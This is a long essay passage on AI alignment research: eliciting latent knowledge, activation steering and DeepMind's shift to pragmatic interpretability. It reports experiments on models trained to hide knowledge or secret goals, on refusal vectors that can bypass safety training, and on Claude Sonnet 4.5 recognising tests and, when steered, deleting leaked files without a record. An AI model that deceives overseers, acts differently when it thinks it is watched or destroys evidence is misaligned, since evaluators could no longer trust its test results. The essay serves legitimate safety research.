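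Christiano left ARC to work on AI safety for the US government and returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

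The 50% from 2021 was the chance that a solution is possible at all, with no deadline, so the 10% figure isn't a reduced version of it. The new plan depends on two claims. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely, but he gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. If the plan fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

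The builder and breaker could have played for years without reaching such a verdict. In reply to a comment, Christiano said that ARC couldn't yet explain "even the simplest networks" to its own satisfaction, and that success on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. He added that ARC could tell it wasn't finished because it had a fairly precise idea of what "explain" meant.

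### Reading knowledge from activations

Other researchers kept the name but dropped the worst-case standard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies open language models, describes the problem as the lack of any surefire way to understand what models believe. Under this description, researchers can start by looking for beliefs in the activations of existing models.

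The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2022, a year before Burns's work on weak supervisors. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's activations for both versions and trained a probe, a very small model that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. They had no correct answers to train it on, so they used the fact that exactly one of the two versions must be true. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions, training reduces

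loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

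A breaker could easily find a counterexample to this method. Someone who has been fooled into thinking that the diamond is in the vault also thinks that "the diamond is gone" is false, so a probe for what people would believe can get as low a loss as a probe for what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues had already considered checking answers for consistency in 2021 and described a dishonest reporter that passes the checks.

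In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, showed that the weakness occurs in real models, whereas ARC's counterexamples had been hypothetical. They proved that probes for arbitrary features can satisfy the same conditions as a probe for truth. They also added one of two random words, "banana" or "shed", to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Probes trained on these prompts tended to detect which word was present instead of what the reviewer thought of the film. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be knowledge.

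Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI built test cases in which they knew what the model knew. They trained "quirky" models to answer questions correctly unless the name Bob appeared in the prompt, in which case the models made systematic errors. They then trained probes on the models' activations in truthful contexts and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, on a standard measure of how well scores separate true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% when the test questions were harder than those used to train it. An anomaly detector in the spirit of ARC's idea scored 0.95 at flagging the untruthful behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

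Training on easy questions and hoping for honesty on hard ones was the first strategy Christiano and colleagues rejected in their 2021 report, but it mostly worked in Mallen and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible, because Christiano and colleagues asked whether the strategy could fail, and Mallen and colleagues measured how often it did. The models in the experiments were also an easy test, because each had learned the right answers and then a simple rule for when to get them wrong, which probably left the truth easy to find. Christiano and colleagues had accepted that honesty might generalise well in practice, and these results are some evidence that it does.

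In 2025 researchers including Bartosz Cywiński and Samuel Marks, who had won $20,000, the largest award in the first round of ARC's contest, trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. An auditor, also a language model, then tried to discover the hidden knowledge with various tools. In at least two of the three settings, the most effective technique was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no access to activations.

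The name helped here because researchers trying to extract a secret will use any method that works, while those who set out to improve probes would have had little reason to try one so simple. In Maslow's terms, researchers chose the tool to fit the problem, even though much of the earlier work under this name had assumed that the answer lay in the activations.

None of these experiments would satisfy the 2021 standard, however high the scores. The researchers planted each secret or quirk themselves, so they knew the right answer and could express it in ordinary words. The vault problem is hard because nobody outside the system knows where the diamond is, and because the predictor may represent the world in concepts that people don't share. Scores on planted secrets therefore can't show how well a technique would work on the vault problem.

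In the titles of recent experiments, "eliciting latent knowledge" usually means getting a model to reveal something researchers already know, while the main 2026 paper from ARC, which coined the name, is about estimating the average output of random networks.

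## Activation steering, named for an operation on a network

Activation steering alters a model's activations while the model runs, whereas researchers who look for latent knowledge in activations mostly read them. Someone who wants a more cheerful chatbot, for example, can measure how the activations on cheerful text differ from those on gloomy text, then add the difference to the chatbot's activations as it writes. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect ends when the person stops adding the difference.

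The name refers only to this operation. Researchers have used it to make models talk about weddings, flatter people less, and refuse requests or stop refusing them, and to check whether a safety test was giving a false result.

### Adding a vector

The usual version starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. A researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector, v. If h is the list of activations at that layer while the model answers a user, steering replaces it with

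h′ = h + av,

where the number a sets the strength. A negative a pushes the model away from the trait.

Real lists have a thousand numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two cheerful prompts give (5, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 4), which average (4, 1, 3). Two gloomy prompts give (0, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 3), which average (1, 2, 3). Then v, the difference between the averages, is (3, −1, 0). If a user asks about a tax form, and the activations are (1, 2, 6), where the 6 represents the topic of tax, adding v with a = 1 gives (4, 1, 6). The model should then give a more cheerful answer that is still about tax.

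With a = 100 the numbers become (301, −98, 6). Later layers rescale their input to a standard size, so only the relative sizes matter. The number for tax, once the largest, is now about a fiftieth of the first, so very little of the question is left. In early tests on GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019, a vector for weddings gave readable sentences at a = 4 and broken fragments at a = 100. But a vector for anger still gave fairly readable text at a = 2,000, and the researchers didn't know why.

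The vector also captures any other difference between the two sets. If the cheerful prompts are mostly about holidays, v will push the model towards holidays as well. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The score of a vector made by simple averaging fell by 46%. The score of their own method, which filters out variation also found in other sets of examples, fell by 12%.

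### From "value editing" to "activation addition"

Alex Turner, who had objected to Holtman's use of "corrigible", and his colleagues first worked on a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They took the network's activations with cheese in the maze, subtracted those without it, and called the result a cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. They called the technique "algebraic value editing" and conjectured that it could deeply change many alignment-relevant properties of a model without retraining it.

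In 2023 the researchers tried activation steering on language models. With a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They picked this striking example from 30 attempts. In about an hour of searching, they didn't find a vector that made the model speak French. They also couldn't get the model to follow an instruction that applied only after a certain word.

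By June 2023 the researchers had replaced the name "algebraic value editing" with "activation addition". The old name included what they hoped to change, a network's values, while the new one describes only what they did. They acknowledged that they knew little about how useful the technique would be. It might let developers improve a model's behaviour by adding a "be nice" vector, or it might only allow "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications".

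In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave the technique another purpose, to bring out abilities that prompts can't reach. They imagined a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Perhaps no prompt could get eloquent mathematics out of it, because it has never seen any, but steering might activate both abilities at once. Their experiments tested simpler things. A wedding vector put wedding words into over 90% of completions, up from about 2%. A vector against toxic language reduced a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, with some loss of fluency and relevance.

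### The uses people found

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs of examples instead of using one. They made vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility. The corrigibility vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it picks the corrigible answer to a multiple-choice question and when it picks the other answer. A model steered this way may sound more willing to accept correction, but it needn't meet any of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. "Corrigibility vector" is therefore the kind of wishful label McDermott warned about, and researchers used it even though the agenda itself is named for its method.

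In 2024 Arditi and colleagues made a vector for refusal. Adding it made models refuse more, and removing it made them refuse less. Xenos and colleagues point out that steering can bypass a model's safety training, but it can also help a model refuse selectively and resist attempts to trick it.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same subtraction to character traits. Lambert explains that the process needs only a plain-language description of a trait and can then run automatically. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that further training has introduced by accident, or use it to monitor a model for the trait, which involves no steering. Another group made ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and combined them to control several traits at once. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* moves the operation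 into training, to keep a model from hallucinating more as it learns new facts. The experimenters also checked that the model learned the facts and kept its general knowledge.

The technique has changed, as have its uses. Some researchers train v instead of computing it from averages. Others rotate the activations, or use a different strength for each word. Like "RLHF", "activation steering" now refers to a family of techniques, including almost any deliberate change to activations that affects what a model writes.

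### Is it better than asking?

A much simpler way to make a chatbot cheerful is to tell it to be cheerful. Such prompting is the baseline for steering, and early comparisons didn't always test it fairly.

*Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, a forum post by Turner about the work on sycophancy, reports that steering did better than prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). Readers pointed out that the prompts only contained examples of answers without flattery and never told the model not to flatter, and one of the researchers agreed that the criticism was fair. Turner had also predicted that steering would add to the benefit of fine-tuning. The experiment couldn't settle this for reducing sycophancy, because each technique had already brought sycophancy close to zero.

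*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using 500 concepts for each of four set-ups on Google's Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion parameters. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any one of them made the overall score 0.

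| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three kinds | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoders, which find vectors without labelled examples | 0.165 |

The difference of averages was one of the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a vector can detect a concept well even if it is poor at producing it. At producing concepts, prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and almost 1.1 on the larger, while the difference of averages scored about 0.24 on both.

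A steering project at Google DeepMind ended because prompting began to outperform it. Turner and Kurzeja had trained steering vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, hoping to make Gemini more factual. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector raised the score by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by four. Google then released a second version that was better at learning from examples. On that version, steering reached 92.6% and prompting reached 95%. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model switched its strong preference to prompting.

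When the researchers checked the data, they found that an apparent gain on a second test came from reversed labels. They also concluded that TruthfulQA itself was a poor measure of truthfulness. They stopped the project and published the result. Turner credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic whose views had predicted the outcome better, and admitted to having been "wrong to be excited about this particular research direction".

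Comparisons from 2026 are less one-sided. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, asked for the same trait at three levels of detail. For autonomy, a model first had to express it in any way, then through self-directed choice, and finally by using the word "self-authored". Averaged over all the traits, the difference of averages on the larger Gemma 2 model scored 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific, while prompting stayed around 3 at every level. For broad personality traits, the two methods scored about the same.

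Newer kinds of vector do better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a way of changing a model's activations, and trains simple models to imitate the change. These models compare well with prompting on AxBench and on personas, but prompting is still better for complicated instructions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they chose and labelled the vectors more carefully, the autoencoders came close to one kind of fine-tuning.

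Xenos and colleagues compared steering with prompting on three models with eight or nine billion parameters each. Their results for Gemma 2 are typical. AxBench is scored from 0 to 2, and the other tests from 0 to 100.

| | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Rimsky and colleagues' method | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
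| Xenos and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Steering does best on three of the four tests here, but I doubt the prompts were as good as they could have been. On TruthfulQA, prompting did worse than leaving the model alone. The prompts were short instructions, while the researchers tuned the steering methods separately for each concept. The Gemini project had dropped steering only after comparing it, on a much more capable model, with a prompt containing 256 worked examples.

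Averages also hide how often steering backfires. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of writing the prompts used to produce a steering vector. All seven worked on average, but results varied widely between individual questions, and steering often had the opposite of its intended effect. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, though it may be tolerable when the aim is only to make a chatbot more cheerful.

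### Steering a model that recognises tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it tested the model on 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as delete evidence. The previous model, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers used steering to find out whether the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

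The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten came from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering the model away from each vector in turn always made it mention tests less often, and sometimes made it misbehave. For most vectors the rate of misbehaviour was either 0% or between 1% and 5%, and the highest was 8% to 9%. When they steered with ten random vectors from a sparse autoencoder, the model never misbehaved.

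In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had leaked a company's techniques to students and could delete the files without leaving a record. Normally it refused. With one of the vectors subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of a test can affect what the model does even when the model doesn't mention the test.

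The experiment gives good evidence that the score of 0% depended partly on the model recognising tests, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use. The comparison with random vectors makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results on one set of scenarios, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effects they could without making the model incoherent, so it doesn't show the true rate. On a test of research sabotage, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test of financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 therefore seems to be real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also concludes that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

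The misbehaviour has two other possible explanations. A vector might mix awareness of tests with something about ethics, in which case subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but couldn't rule it out. Steering might also have made the model reason less well. The steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, whereas an unsteered model usually does discuss it when it misbehaves in these scenarios.

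A cleaner experiment would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when they are being evaluated, so that researchers know what steering should reveal. Such checks are becoming more important. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

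AxBench's finding that prompting works better than steering probably doesn't apply to this use. Telling the model in the prompt that a scenario is real might only make it more suspicious, whereas a steering vector adds no text for it to read.

### Dropping a use and keeping the technique

Because the name "activation steering" doesn't specify an aim, people can test each use separately by checking whether adding a vector works better than a good prompt. The Gemini project got a clear answer within one model upgrade and stopped. Researchers on an agenda named for its aim rarely get such a clear signal. ARC, for instance, worked for years on eliciting latent knowledge before it had a goal specific enough to tell whether it had failed.

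The same feature makes the technique very hard to abandon. Each failure counts against one use, one model or one way of computing the vector. Turner and Kurzeja remained excited about a version that steers only under certain conditions. Wu and colleagues found that steering performed far worse than prompting, but still wrote that steering "has not yet exhausted its potential". The original conjecture, that adding vectors can deeply change the properties of a model that matter for alignment, could have failed more generally, but AxBench doesn't test it. AxBench takes its concepts from labels that sparse autoencoders had already produced, many of them about particular words, so its test problems were partly chosen to suit the tools, as Maslow feared.

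Funding hasn't forced researchers to settle on one purpose for steering either, because the backers didn't need to agree on one. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the first experiments on GPT-2-XL, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for AxBench. Google DeepMind employed the team that tried to make Gemini more truthful. Several of the researchers who used steering to change personality and emotion in models work at a company called Tavus.

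The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the best argument for continuing to develop a technique after it falls short. The audit took place months after AxBench, and it would have been harder if researchers had abandoned steering because prompts were better at making a model discuss a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. As Maslow recommended, the auditors started with a problem, a test result they couldn't trust, and then chose steering to investigate it.

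## An interpretability team that moved from a method to goals

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained that it now chose a problem first and a technique second. It used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example of how it wanted to work. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people may be able to understand. It would have expected sparse autoencoders to make steering easier, but in the audit they did no better than a vector made from one pair of prompts.

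The team kept the same employer and still called itself a mechanistic interpretability team, so this case comes closer than the six agendas to showing what happens when only the organising question changes. The comparison is imperfect because models became much more capable over the same period and the team had been disappointed with its main technique.

### Where the name came from

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that most interpretability research in machine learning then dealt with image classifiers, and that the usual method was to highlight the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. Many people had begun to distrust these highlights. Olah wanted a name for a different approach, working out how a network's neurons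 and connections carry out a computation. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" combines an aim with a restriction on method. "Interpretability" refers to understanding a model, and "mechanistic" means the explanation must come from the model's inner workings.

The restriction soon loosened. By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest required research to identify causes inside the network. The second covered any study of a network's internals, and the third covered all interpretability research. The fourth covered whatever came out of one community, many of whose members had entered the field through AI safety, so a paper could count as mechanistic because of who wrote it. An older community had studied the insides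 of language models since about 2016, often with similar methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe think its members began to adopt the newer community's label partly for financial and social reasons.

This is technique drift, and it went further than with RLHF, whose name still referred to ways of training a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to restore a strict meaning in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* by requiring explanations to be causal and falsifiable. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe the field's scope and standards as evolving in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

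The DeepMind team began with the aim of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. In 2024, though, it worked mostly on one technique that might serve that aim, and measured its progress by that technique's scores.

### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that represents a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Some SAEs have about a million latents. Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept, such as question marks or living rooms.

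Each latent has a strength f and a direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations, h. Leaving out a constant, the SAE rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the version the DeepMind team used, training reduces

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active latents).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is λ times the number of nonzero latents. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 6), and the SAE has latents for cheerfulness, politeness and tax with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Using only cheerfulness and tax, the SAE can reconstruct (3, 0, 6), with an error of 1. Adding politeness removes the error. If λ is 2, the loss is 1 + 4 = 5 without politeness and 6 with it, so training favours leaving it out. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 2 without politeness and 1.5 with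 it, so training favours including it.

Allowing more active latents reduces the error, so researchers plot error against the number of active latents. A new design counts as an improvement if its error is lower for the same number. The DeepMind team produced designs that improved on this measure, and showed that SAEs still worked on large models.

The team later found that it couldn't tell how useful these improvements were. Zero error would have been ideal, but nobody expected it, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, called the scores "pretty mediocre metrics" in a talk, and didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024 (Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

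A bad description can also score well. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, of which ten are active on an average word. That average could come from each latent being active on 1% of words, as one would expect if they stood for specific concepts, or from the same ten being active on every word and the other 990 on none. Real SAEs had a milder form of this fault, with some latents that were active very often and seemed to mean nothing in particular. When the team changed the penalty to discourage them, reconstruction became slightly worse, but the latents became no harder to interpret and perhaps a little easier.

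*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more direct test, using artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Language models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that an SAE can score high while missing most of the features it is supposed to find.

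### Testing SAEs against simpler tools

The team then looked for a task it could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They used activations from a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text, as when a user asks only for the word count of a dangerous instruction.

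They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, taken from different datasets and altered with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, to do better on data similar to the training set. They expected a probe that used a few SAE latents to do better on new data, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

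The ordinary probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. A probe using one latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe did well on familiar data but distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another comparison suggests one reason, which is that the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Using the rebuilt activations lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on new data. In 1,000 such pairs from the new data, the ordinary probe would get about one wrong and the probe on rebuilt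 activations about 50.

This task could show that SAEs were worse than the simple probe, but it could hardly show that they were better, because the probe was nearly perfect. The team also came to doubt its prediction, since "harmful intent" might not be a combination of a few simple concepts. In that case, even an ideal SAE would have no advantage.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, tested SAEs more widely, on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on a validation set, then measured its performance on separate test data. When the candidates included SAE probes, these were chosen for 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or unevenly divided between the two answers. In a separate test on eight datasets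 with altered prompts, such as prompts in another language, they often did worse than a standard probe. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the SAE advantage disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline.

Other groups had disappointing results on different tasks. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge useful for bioweapons by holding related latents at fixed values, but simpler methods worked better. SAEs had scored far below prompting on steering in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen later disputed how fair that test was.

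SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data for the harmful-request project. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this, which also improved the data for the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler tools could uncover such flaws too.

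Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, mainly because, after so much investment by so many people, it was still hard to find a realistic task on which SAEs beat a well-made baseline. They didn't think any single failure justified the decision. They kept SAEs as a tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. They also wrote, "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail", which is close to Maslow's point about fitting problems to techniques.

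### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

At first the team kept part of its old rule for choosing problems. In early 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for researchers to apply model internals to practical problems, and told applicants that if these techniques couldn't beat baselines such as a changed system prompt, "we should work on a different problem". By December the team's advice had nearly reversed. The team still advised researchers to look for problems that suited their skills, but to solve the problem they chose with whatever worked.

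The December programme asks them to do this in order:

1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence.
2. Find a proxy task on today's models that gives objective results and tracks progress toward that goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Develop something more complicated only if these fail.

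The team calls the third step method minimalism. In its Gemini shutdown experiment, for instance, the team read the model's reasoning, changed the prompt and stopped there. To judge a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success on it would convince them they had made progress toward the North Star. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, because the team can't see which goal it would serve.

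In a companion post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists its goals. One is to determine whether a model that has done something harmful, such as adding a security hole to monitoring code, was scheming or confused. Another is to build monitors that take little compute and catch a model's worst actions. The team also wants to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test.

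Suppose a team worries that a future system will hide its real goal from its developers. The team's North Star is to be able to find such goals. As a proxy task, one group trains a current model to have a secret goal, and a second group, which isn't told the goal, tries to discover it. The second group can ask the model directly and read its reasoning, then write the first words of a confession, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. If none of this works, the group can try SAEs or invent a new method.

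Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game like this, which Google DeepMind praises but finds flawed. The investigators received a set of training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Suppose such a search finds the goal in nine models out of ten. That shows investigators can find a goal that somebody has written down, but a goal that developed by accident during training might leave no document to find. If the score drops from 90% to 20% without the documents, most of the original success reflected little progress toward the North Star.

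The confession method could also mislead as models improve. A commenter on the team's post argued that it works because current models don't expect it, and that more capable models will. The commenter suggested first teaching a test model about the method, to see whether it still works on a model that expects it. One of the post's authors replied that they preferred to find a good proxy in an ordinary model where possible, because artificially trained models may have quirks that don't generalise.

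The team therefore recommends that researchers keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and replace the proxy when it does. This is the main protection against repeating the experience with reconstruction error, and it depends on researchers being willing to give up a measure on which they are doing well.

Researchers may also start from curiosity. The team suggests that they explore for about two weeks and then look for a task that would confirm what they found. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once.

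### Objections from people who want deeper understanding

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. It would have been even worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years, the team's time frame. Ngo wanted more research that tries to understand something fundamental about intelligence.

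Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI. The team had partly conceded the point about discovery in its post, accepting that undirected research might produce the most important insights. It said its members disagreed about how much of this research to do, but it thought too many interpretability researchers already worked this way because they enjoyed it.

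Newton's example shows that requiring a plan in advance would have excluded some great discoveries, but it doesn't help us decide which of today's unplanned projects deserve another year. *In Defense of Curiosity*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), makes a similar case with Galileo, who had a telescope good enough to spot distant ships and pointed it at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say that Galileo had a question and an observation that could help answer it. That is fairly close to what the DeepMind team recommends, although Galileo's question had no practical use.

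Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original ambition four days after the team's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

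Gao says that ambitious research does have ways to measure progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of parts that work together, of more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It checked these circuits by replacing everything else in the network with average values. However, the team had trained these models specially to be easy to interpret, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2022. Gao also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures proposed so far.

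A commenter asked what "ambitious" meant here, since no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. If the goal was only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The two sides disagree more about when to measure than about what to measure. If Gao is right about the debugger, a thorough understanding of a model should eventually make its hidden goals easier to find, and the DeepMind team's proxy tasks would show that. The team says it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably worked. But a method that needs ten years of development will perform worse than prompting for most of that time, so anyone who funds only the best current method will never learn whether it works. Nanda said in the same talk that the ambitious approach had been of no use in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. His description is fair,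 but one case is weak evidence about what the approach could do after another decade.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran that audit, disagrees more mildly. It uses objective tasks to confirm a finding but doesn't find them very helpful along the way. According to Google DeepMind, the audit's steering experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project started from the question "What is the Assistant?", and researchers spent a month or two on it without a clear goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the model's usual character, and only then thought of tasks to test it on. They might have stopped too early under the DeepMind team's deadline, even with one extension.

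The DeepMind team's leading example of its approach therefore came from people who don't fully follow it. The team explains this by those people's good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. That is plausible, but the audit is still better evidence for choosing important problems and simple methods than for setting a proxy task at the start.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the critic Yogesh argues that the programme tries to judge work both by how much researchers learn about a model and by how much they improve some safety measure. Studying a model's internals is slower than treating it as a black box, but both kinds of work have to beat the same baselines. Yogesh expects improvement on the safety measure to decide which projects continue, until nobody asks separately what researchers have learned.

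Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and that the translation may describe things that aren't there. This shows that a tool can be convenient without giving a traceable explanation, but not that researchers gave up a better explanation to improve a safety score. The DeepMind team also allows proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. If researchers choose tasks like that, scoring well on safety need not conflict with scoring well on understanding. Yogesh's warning applies more to monitoring, where a probe can work well without anyone learning why.

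### "Semantics are unimportant here"

On 22 December 2025, three weeks after announcing its new approach, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its 2024 collection of SAEs. The release is consistent with keeping SAEs as a tool, and work on a release of that size probably began well before December. Most of the evidence that the new approach works comes from projects the team did before the announcement. In one, the team searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour and found signs that the model sometimes recognised tests, along with outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". The team's claim that the approach has already proved more promising is therefore mostly a judgement of its own work.

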